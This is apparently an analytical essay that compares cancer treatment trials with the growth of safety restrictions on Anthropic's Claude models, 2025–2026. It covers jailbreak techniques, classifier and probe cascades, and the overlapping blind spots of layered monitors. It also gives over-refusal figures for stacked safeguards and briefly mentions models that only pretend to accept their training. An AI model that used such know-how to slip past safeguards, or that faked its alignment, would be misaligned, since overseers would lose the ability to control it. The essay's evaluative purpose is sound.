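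The harm also had to be small enough not to hide the benefit. A trial of any size will find no effect on survival if the treatment prevents three breast cancer deaths per hundred women and causes three deaths from heart disease. The harms of the extended operation were surgical, came early, and affected nearly every patient. Much of the harm from radiation came late, and better aim could reduce it.

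These two reasons do not explain everything, because the older radiation trials found no reduction even in breast cancer deaths. Those trials were small, and most did not irradiate the chest wall in women whose armpit nodes were affected, so cancer could return there instead. Drug treatment also differed, with 62 per cent of women having chemotherapy in the newer trials and 20 per cent in the older ones. Lohrisch had argued that treating the nodes would matter more once drugs could destroy distant deposits. The pooled data neither confirm this nor rule it out. Within the newer trials, the benefit did not differ significantly between women who had drugs and women who did not, but few women went without drugs.

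Fisher's theory also needs a correction. In the newer trials, radiation to the nodes reduced distant recurrences by 14 per cent, which could not have happened if every woman with cancer in her nodes already had distant deposits. Doctors may have recorded some recurrences behind the ribs as distant ones, but deaths from breast cancer fell too. A few women apparently have cancer that has reached these nodes and gone no further, as the surgeons of the 1950s had hoped. But the surgeons were wrong about how many such women there were, and probably also wrong that a large operation was a good way to save them.

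None of this shows that surgeons were wrong to abandon the extended operation. Radiation can now treat the same nodes without opening the chest, and it remains uncertain whether even radiation improves overall survival. But the surgical trials could not have detected a small benefit, so "no benefit" is a poor summary of their results.

The benefit can also disappear when other treatments improve. *Omitting Regional Nodal Irradiation after Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy* (Mamounas, Bandos and colleagues, 2025) studied women whose armpit nodes contained cancer before chemotherapy and none afterwards. Adding radiation to the nodes did not reduce recurrences or breast cancer deaths. Similarly, older trials had found that radiation to the chest wall after mastectomy raised survival by several percentage points in women with a few affected nodes, but *Post-Mastectomy Chest Wall Irradiation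 Effects on 10-Year Survival in Early Breast Cancer* notes that drug treatment in those trials was poor by current standards. In the new trial, described in HealthDay's *Chest wall irradiation does not improve survival in intermediate-risk breast cancer*, radiation cut chest-wall recurrences from 2.5 to 1.1 per cent, but 76.2 per cent of women who received it were alive and free of disease, compared with 75.5 per cent of those who did not.

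### Testing whether less is enough

Veronesi and colleagues describe how cancer doctors in the 1970s changed their aim from the "maximum tolerable" treatment to the "minimum effective" one. The new aim calls for a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether doing less is worse by more than a stated amount.

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept in exchange for sparing patients the treatment. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin, they can conclude that the lesser treatment is non-inferior. If the interval crosses the margin, they cannot, even when the two groups did equally well. Small trials produce wide intervals, so they usually fail to show non-inferiority, whereas in an ordinary trial a small sample makes it easy to report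 "no difference".

Two recent trials have used this method to test leaving out armpit surgery altogether. By then, in many patients, surgeons had already stopped removing all the armpit nodes and instead did a sentinel node biopsy, which removes only the first nodes to receive lymph from the tumour. The surgeon finds these nodes with a dye or tracer.

The SOUND trial began in Milan in 2012. It enrolled women with tumours up to two centimetres across whose armpits looked normal on ultrasound, and assigned them to a biopsy or to no armpit surgery. The researchers expected 96.5 per cent of women to be alive without distant spread after five years and would accept 94 per cent, a margin of 2.5 points. Among the 1,405 women analysed, the figure was 97.7 per cent with the biopsy and 98.0 per cent without it. The upper limit of the 90 per cent confidence interval for the hazard ratio was 1.54, below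 the 1.74 that corresponds to the margin. At the observed survival, a ratio of 1.54 would mean a loss of about 1.2 points.

INSEMA, a larger trial in Germany and Austria, reported in 2025. Its main analysis compared survival without invasive cancer in 4,858 women treated with or without armpit surgery. The researchers would accept a fall in five-year survival from 88 to 85 per cent without the surgery, or a hazard ratio of up to 1.27. Survival was 91.9 per cent without armpit surgery and 91.7 per cent with it. The upper confidence limit of the hazard ratio was 1.14, equivalent to a loss of about one percentage point. Cancer returned in the armpit slightly more often without surgery (1.0 against 0.3 per cent), but those women had less arm swelling and pain.

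In SOUND, about 14 per cent of the women who had the biopsy had cancer in their nodes. Presumably a similar share of the women in the other group had cancerous nodes that were left in place, as in B-04. Unlike in B-04, the researchers had decided in advance how much harm they needed to rule out.

These trials have shown that, in women with small tumours and a normal ultrasound, leaving out the biopsy is unlikely to worsen five-year outcomes by more than the margin. This does not prove that the biopsy is useless. Whether the margin is acceptable is a value judgement, and a few percentage points can be a large relative increase. SOUND's margin would have let the risk of distant spread or death rise from 3.5 to 6 per cent, a relative increase of about 70 per cent. The method also requires enough bad outcomes for a reliable comparison, which would be a problem for anyone testing an AI restriction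 this way.

When patients do not receive their assigned treatment, the two groups become more alike, which can hide a real difference and produce a false success. For this reason, INSEMA's main analysis included only women treated according to the plan, although this gave up some of the protection that randomisation provides. Five years is also a short follow-up for a slow disease. In the EORTC trial, an important difference took fifteen years to appear.

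When doctors remove one treatment after another, small losses can also add up. If each trial compares the new, smaller treatment with the one just before it and allows a loss of 2.5 points, three successful trials could together permit a loss of 7.5 points. Only a comparison of the final treatment with the original would reveal the total loss.

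## How restrictions on frontier AI models accumulated, May 2025 to June 2026

AI developers were adding restrictions to their models while cancer doctors were testing which treatments they could leave out. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has published an unusually full record of what it added and why. At the start of 2025, it relied mainly on training its models to refuse dangerous requests. By June 2026, its newest public model also had automated checks for several kinds of request, and an older model answered most biology questions in its place.

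| Date | Restriction on Anthropic's models | Threat named | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | Refusal training | Misuse, including help with weapons | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Classifiers on Claude Opus 4, with monitoring | People with basic scientific training making biological weapons | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview for selected organisations only | Cyberattacks | Anthropic |
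| June 9, 2026 | Classifiers on Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattacks, weapons research by well-resourced groups, copying of the model | Anthropic |
| June 9, 2026 | Hidden limits on AI development work | Rivals building powerful AI faster, with weaker safeguards | Anthropic |
| June 12, 2026 | Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | National security, without details | US government |

### From refusal training to weapons classifiers

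Before May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under baseline protections that included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People could get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to ignore its restrictions. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject, so an attacker can reuse it for many questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that effective universal jailbreaks were public and widely known for most AI models at the time.

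In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a second layer of restrictions, classifiers that read requests and answers in real time and blocked those that would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) attributes the timing to Opus 4's test results. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to these weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the extra protection. It called the classifiers precautionary and said it might remove them if the model proved to be below the company's danger threshold.

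Most of the evidence that the classifiers worked came from attempts to get past them. In a public challenge, testers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded with the first question, only four succeeded with all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. But the challenge tested an earlier classifier for a different kind of weapon, and Anthropic warned that the smaller classifiers it released might be less robust.

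Before the release, the company also disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks, producing about 10,000 examples. The new classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of them. That is a strong result for those 25 questions, but it is weaker evidence about other questions than a test on 10,000 unrelated examples would be.

The report does not state how many of the blocked requests Opus 4 would have refused anyway, so these figures do not show how much the classifiers added. They probably added a lot, since refusal training was so easy to get around. But blocking requests is an intermediate goal, as preventing local recurrence was for surgeons. The final goal is to prevent attacks, and Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet give a well-grounded numerical estimate of the risk of an attack.

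### Monitoring for what gets through

Anthropic also prepared for the classifiers to fail. It ran slower, more powerful classifiers over conversations afterwards to find jailbreaks, and paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal one. Contractors watched public forums and black markets. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the classifiers, and the company vetted applicants by hand.

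Anthropic gave no figure for how often this monitoring caught an attacker, but it tested its method for repairing the classifiers. Training on variations of reported jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 to 0.53 per cent, but it also raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. This test is more informative than most because it measured both the added protection and the added false positives from a single change.

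Anthropic expected that an effective public jailbreak would exist on no more than one day in five to ten. Whether that is good enough depends on how an attacker would use the model. The company's experts thought that someone with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would keep losing access as jailbreaks stopped working. Someone who needed only an afternoon's help could wait for a day when one worked. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker in this second case, but considered it a less likely threat.

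Anthropic did not extend the classifiers to every model. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the most capable model still under only the baseline protections, because the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry was noticeably weaker. This selective use of classifiers was closer to Urban's choice of patients with inner tumours than to Halsted's rule of operating on every neck.

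### Restricting who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests. In April the company finished a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software, through its Project Glasswing programme.

The threat was that attackers would use the model to find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, compares them with Mythos Preview and with Claude Opus 4.8, which was available to the public. The company ran these tests with safeguards off:

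| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a full working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| Found a flaw in open-source software and gained some control over its memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| Reproduced a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

The improvement was very large in writing exploits but small in reproducing known flaws. The Firefox test also left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits might not have worked against an ordinary user. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, judged that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could both attack small, poorly protected company networks once they had access.

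The limited release was therefore a response to a measured rise in capability, and Anthropic had a stronger case for it than for the precautionary classifiers of 2025. Its effect on actual attacks is unknown. Attackers without access to Mythos Preview could still use other models, so the restriction denied them only the capability it had beyond the best public model. On one test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview reached 69 per cent of the possible steps, against 40 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 34 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That suggests the extra capability was worth withholding, though test scores cannot be converted into a number of attacks.

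### How Claude Fable 5 handled a request

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a model of this strength to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with additional safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model, went to Project Glasswing's partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

A simple detector called a probe checked all of Fable 5's traffic for signs of hacking by examining the model's internal activity. It passed anything suspicious to a second AI system, which read the exchange. Whether the exchange was blocked depended on both verdicts. Other classifiers looked for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one.

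When a request was flagged in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered as a fallback and the user saw a notice saying so. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback themselves. The weapons classifiers introduced in 2025 remained in place for the most dangerous biology requests.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It did not estimate how many more attacks this would reveal.

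According to Anthropic's launch announcement, early data showed no fallback in more than 95 per cent of sessions. This figure does not measure how often the classifiers were wrong, because the other sessions include both dangerous and harmless requests. It is also an average over all users, so it does not show the difference between a biologist, who would have seen fallbacks constantly, and a novelist, who might never have seen one.

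### The evidence for the new classifiers

For cybersecurity, Anthropic came close to measuring the marginal benefit. The underlying model wrote a full exploit in 88.4 per cent of the Firefox attempts without the new safeguards, but made no progress on the company's hacking tests with them on and fallback switched off. Since the model was the same, the safeguards must account for the difference. In normal use, the fallback would give a user roughly the capability of Opus 4.8. The comparison does not separate the effect of the probe from that of the second classifier, and nobody in these tests was trying to evade the safeguards.

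Other tests did involve evasion. An automated attacker that could restart whenever the safeguards blocked it completed 73 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5. Fable 5 is the most capable of the three, so its restrictions almost certainly explain the fall. But the models also differed in training, so the test cannot show how much of the fall the classifiers caused.

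Human testers found the safeguards hard but not impossible to break. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards, produced two jailbreaks for individual tasks and no universal one. The UK AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, the institute sometimes got several steps of an attack from the model but could not reliably complete a long one.

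The published evidence on biology was mainly about what the model could do. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could replace scarce expertise. But every team used the model, so the exercise could not show how the non-specialists would have done without it, and with only six teams, luck may have influenced the ranking.

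Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell just short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapons, though it thought the model could already help expert teams. Four months earlier, the company had judged that Opus 4.6 could not give such teams meaningful help, and the only measure it listed against this threat was further testing of its models. The new restriction was therefore a response to increased capability as well as to a theoretical risk.

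The restriction was much broader than that evidence required. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Harmful and useful research can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. Waiting for classifiers that could better tell the two apart would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

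The broad restriction was a reasonable alternative to delaying the release. Programmers got a better model sooner, and biologists could still use Opus 4.8, as they would have during a delay. This supports a temporary restriction but does not show that questions about symptoms or coursework were dangerous. Surgeons who could not see where a cancer ended also removed a wide margin, but they could not put the tissue back, whereas Anthropic could narrow its classifiers and began to do so in August.

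Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the model itself. Adding another classifier, even a perfect one, would not prevent such theft, just as removing more lymph nodes would not cure a patient whose cancer had already reached the liver. The classifiers could still stop less capable groups, and the company did not believe that states were making such theft a priority.

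Anthropic gave less evidence for the distillation classifier. It said it had previously found large-scale attempts to copy its models in authoritarian countries, and feared that the copies would lack safeguards. It gave no figures for how well the classifier detected such attempts or how much it slowed them.

The system card also compares the models' responses to harmful requests across 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. Mythos 5, which lacks the new safeguards, responded harmlessly to 97.1 per cent of them, and Fable 5, which has them, to 96.9 per cent. The new classifiers made no measurable difference, presumably because most of these requests fell outside the subjects they cover. A much simpler layer, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model in its own app, raised Fable 5's figure to 98.5 per cent, although refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0.01 to 0.49 per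 cent. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the instructions raised the share of appropriate responses from 58 to 96 per cent. The margin of error on the 58 per cent figure was 14 points, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

The overall risk ratings cannot show whether the restrictions worked. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In June, with more restrictions in place, it rated the risk low. Models had also become more capable, so the higher rating does not mean that the added restrictions failed. Hospital totals in Halsted's day had the same problem, because operations and patients were changing at the same time.

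### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 had one restriction that users could not see. When classifiers detected work on building the most advanced AI models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train large models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which lists the methods: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or using a slightly retrained version.

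Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been much larger. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30 per cent of their requests or more. They may have been heavy users, in which case the share would be lower.

Anthropic was concerned that other developers would build dangerous systems faster without adequate safeguards. It gave an argument for this concern, said it was uncertain how serious the risk was, and published no measurement of how much the limits would slow anyone down. Of the restrictions Anthropic chose, this one most resembles the extended mastectomy, because a theory predicted a benefit that nobody had measured.

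Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several of their arguments. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for others, so the most advanced work would continue and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limits would hinder scientists who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said only that the limits would not affect the vast majority of coding work.

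The secrecy also kept outsiders from evaluating the restriction. A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened the model, and so could not count false positives.

The next day Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8. It explained, as reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. As with biology, the wish to release the model quickly had shaped the restriction. This time the company had kept the restriction narrow by hiding it, and making it visible risked more false positives.

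### Restrictions from the government

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company shut both models off for everyone.

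Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that a jailbreak had prompted the directive. The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this technique revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Officials may have had evidence they did not share. But if Anthropic's description is accurate, withdrawing the models did little to reduce that danger, and every customer lost access.

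*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This resembled the limited release of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had chosen that restriction itself. The government's decisions are therefore poor evidence of what either company thought its model needed.

Fable 5 returned on July 1. The Commerce Department had dropped its controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained another classifier, which Free Press Journal reports blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. RANE (2026) notes that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8.

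Blocking one technique 99 per cent of the time is a good result, but the classifier's marginal benefit depends on how much harm that technique could have done. According to Anthropic, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from other public models. If so, the new classifier prevented very little harm, and its main benefit was helping to get the model back to its users.

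## Measuring what one more layer adds

To find the marginal benefit of a new layer, a developer has to know how well it catches the requests that the existing layers miss.

### Harmful requests that get past both layers

Suppose people send a model 100 harmful requests and the first layer misses 10. If a second layer misses 10 per cent of those, one request gets through. If it misses 60 per cent, six get through.

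Write *m*₁ for the share of harmful requests that the first layer misses, and *m*₂|₁ for the share of those misses that the second layer also misses. The share that gets past both is *m*₁ × *m*₂|₁, so the second layer's marginal benefit, as a share of all harmful requests, is

*m*₁ × (1 − *m*₂|₁).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the same formula for defences against jailbreaks. With *m*₁ at 10 per cent, it gives:

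| Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses | Requests that get past both, per 100 | Marginal benefit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

Testing the second layer alone cannot distinguish these three cases, because it could miss 10 of the 100 requests in each. In the middle row, it would miss six of the 10 that the first layer missed and four of the other 90.

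Multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this assumption matters. If ten safety measures each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate is still 10 per cent, so nine of the measures add no protection.

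A layer's marginal benefit also depends on which other layers are present. In the middle row, each layer stops only 4 more requests out of 100 than the other stops alone, but together they stop 94. A developer who removed both because each added little would let all 100 through.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

When any layer can block a request on its own, false positives accumulate. If five layers each wrongly block 1 per cent of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they block about 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). If all five block the same harmless requests, the total stays at 1 per cent. Overlap between layers therefore reduces both their combined false positives and their combined protection.

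Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a new layer stops an additional 4% of harmful requests but blocks an additional 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it stops four more harmful ones and blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones. That may be a good trade if the four could help someone start an epidemic, but a very bad one if they were requests for insults.

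Developers can avoid many false positives with a cascade, in which a first layer that uses little compute flags suspicious requests and a second layer decides whether to block them. Suppose two independent layers each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless ones. If either layer can block a request, together they miss 1 per cent of harmful requests and block about 2 per cent of harmless ones. If both have to flag it, as in a cascade, they block only 0.01 per cent of harmless requests but miss 19 per cent of harmful ones. The second layer in a cascade therefore helps by sparing harmless requests, and the first has to be very sensitive because the second checks only what the first flags.

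### Running the same requests through every combination

The most direct way to measure what a layer adds is to run a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests with each layer on and off, alone and in combination. Researchers then measure how much harm the layers stop and how much they hinder harmless work, including through refusals, worse answers and extra computing.

Researchers can test every combination of layers on the same requests. Surgeons could not compare operations this way, because each woman could have only one.

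Testing every combination of layers takes four runs for two layers and 32 for five. A smaller design runs the full system and then leaves out one layer at a time, which takes six runs for five layers. It measures what each layer adds to the current system, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed two overlapping layers at once.

The number of requests still limits what a study can detect. If a layer catches nothing new among *n* harmful requests, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the share it would catch is about 3/*n*, or 1 per cent for 300 requests. Ruling out a benefit of one request in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests. Tests with a fixed set of requests can also overstate the protection, because a determined attacker would adapt to the new layer.

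*The Price of Safety* (2026) uses this design to measure how much defences reduce the performance of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The four defences protect an agent's stored memory against planted information. The researchers changed one defence at a time, kept the model, questions and scoring the same, and then ran all four together. In their first attempt at the full set, the defences interfered with each other, and one could no longer reach the stored memories and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the runs they reported. A fault that didn't crash the program could have been mistaken for a real loss of performance from using four layers.

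### What Anthropic's classifiers added

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added layers to an Anthropic model one at a time. They tested it on a random tenth of the requests that paid testers had written to get past the classifiers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's.

| Layers in place | Successful attacks | Share of remaining attacks the new layer stopped |
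|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| Refusal training | 14% | 13% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% | 86% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% | 75% |

The first figure is low for a model without restrictions, probably because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. Even so, the classifiers added far more than refusal training did on these requests in these results. However, how much each layer adds depends on the order. The classifier on answers added only 1.5 points because it came last, and it might have stopped most of the 14 per cent if it had been the only classifier.

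The system that the testers attacked refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. An improved version let fewer attacks through and wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent, but nobody had designed attacks against it.

Sharma and colleagues also built classifiers for chemical weapons alone. On a set of automatically generated attacks, these cut the success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry. They also increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent.

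Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later designs:

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cascade of two such classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
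| A cascade that starts with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computing is beyond doubt. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker because testers found so few and because the designs protected different models. If the first and last designs were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

The paper contrasts its final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025. The comparison with 0.073 per cent is fairer, because that is the rate for the researchers' own version of the older design. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

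In the final cascade design, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage. The system refused 0.05 per cent of traffic, so the second stage must have cleared about 99 per cent of what the probe flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues then tested which pairs of layers worked best, using about 7,000 exchanges from their testers. A probe combined with a small classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers did, although the two classifiers cost more to run. The researchers set every combination to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of conversations, so the better pair's advantage did not come from blocking more harmless requests. It probably came from the probe making different errors, since the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other.

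### Filtering training data, alone and with another layer

A classifier offers little protection for an open-weight model, which anybody can download and change, because users can run the model without the classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. They trained models from scratch with and without documents on dual-use biology. They also applied circuit-breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. They tested each method alone, both together and neither, which is the full two-layer design.

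The two methods had different weaknesses. Filtered models still knew little about the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, while circuit-breaking wore off quickly even when the further training was on unrelated text. But a filtered model could answer a question if the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, and circuit-breaking largely prevented this. Using both methods gave better protection in some tests and similar protection in the rest. No combination was effective when the researchers provided both further training and the passage.

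Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a third measure, training the model on deliberately false documents about the same biology. They expected teaching the model wrong facts to work better than leaving the facts out, and an earlier experiment by Anthropic had supported the idea. They found no compelling evidence that adding this training to filtering worked better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess. Like the extended mastectomy, this measure was plausible in theory, but the researchers could compare models with and without it before anyone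 relied on it.

These tests measured answers to exam questions, which are only distantly related to actual harm. On the original test, a model could also score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

### When layers miss the same requests

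The clearest measurements of overlap come from Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Yang tested five layers on the same 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. One layer was a list of 174 text patterns, and the other four were AI models acting as judges. 560 of the actions were dangerous enough that a layer should have blocked them.

One judge missed 59 of the 560. The table compares two ways of adding a second layer to it:

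| Second layer | Missed when tested alone | Missed by both layers | Extra actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 75 | 7 | 52 |
| Another AI judge | 59 | 29 | 30 |

The text patterns were less accurate than the second judge but added much more, because they missed only 12 per cent of what the first judge had missed, compared with 49 per cent for the second judge. Using judges from different companies did not help in the comparisons with reliable records.

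Improving a layer can also add nothing to the whole system. Yang gave the text patterns an extra set of rules for cloud computing, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. A developer who had tested only the text patterns would have reported a 20 per cent reduction in misses. But the improved patterns caught no dangerous action that the old patterns and any three of the judges had all missed. The test included 560 dangerous actions, so the true gain could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent.

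The results depend on whether referring an action to a human reviewer counts as stopping it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4 per cent of the 560 if referrals count as stopped, and 9.8 per cent if they count as missed. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The right way to count them depends on whether a company has people available to review the referrals.

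Yang's results also do not show that text patterns are a good layer everywhere. The patterns missed 53 per cent on a collection of actions they were not written for. Nobody in the study was trying to evade them, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write actions to avoid them.

Layers can miss the same harmful requests even when they work in different ways, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that 90 per cent of harmful requests are easy and 10 per cent are hard. Two layers each miss 2 per cent of the easy ones and 82 per cent of the hard ones, independently within each group. Each layer then misses 10 per cent overall, but both miss the same request 6.8 per cent of the time, rather than the 1 per cent expected if their misses were independent overall. Yang estimated that shared difficulty accounted for between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess overlap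 between judges, depending on the measure of difficulty. If difficulty is the main cause, a developer gains little from a layer that works differently unless it is also good at recognising the hard requests.

In adversarial tests, layered systems have been weaker than the results for their separate layers suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers around a small open model from 2023, both separately and together. The strongest layer was a guard classifier that checked both requests and answers.

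| Layers in place | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding the other six layers to the guard classifier produced no detectable improvement in protection and more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts. The guard classifier alone had left only 3 per cent of attacks to stop, so the other layers could not have added much protection. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because the harmless prompts in the test were counterparts to the harmful ones. Still, no other result in this section more closely resembles the extended mastectomy, because the extra layers added a large burden and no measurable benefit.

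Without the guard classifier, the other six layers let 57 per cent of attacks through. The best of the six let 65 per cent through by itself, so combining them helped. But the rate predicted from the separate tests was 47 per cent, so the improvement was less than half of what was expected.

The separate tests also underestimated how many harmless prompts the prototype system would refuse. At least one layer refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts when tested by itself. The full system refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself. Two of the layers change the model's instructions or the way it produces an answer, so they can cause new refusals when they operate together. The calculation that gave 4.9 per cent for five layers is valid only if the layers do not affect each other in this way.

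A layer's benefit can also depend on the kind of attack. Against a second kind, the guard classifier let through 19 per cent instead of 3. That left more for the other layers to catch, so a layer that looks redundant in one test may be useful in another.

Dung and Mai studied seven methods that developers use, or might use, to train models to behave safely. To find shared weaknesses, they checked each method against seven conditions that could make it fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgments are three of the cheapest methods, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. One of these conditions is that the model only pretends to have accepted its training. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method with different weaknesses to a more reliable one with the same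 weaknesses.

Yang's text patterns are a small practical example of that advice. Dung and Mai, however, based their table on argument rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. Their text also contradicts the table on whether one method is vulnerable to deceptive models.

### What evaluation guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. Developers should state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also recommends that outsiders gather or check some of the evidence.

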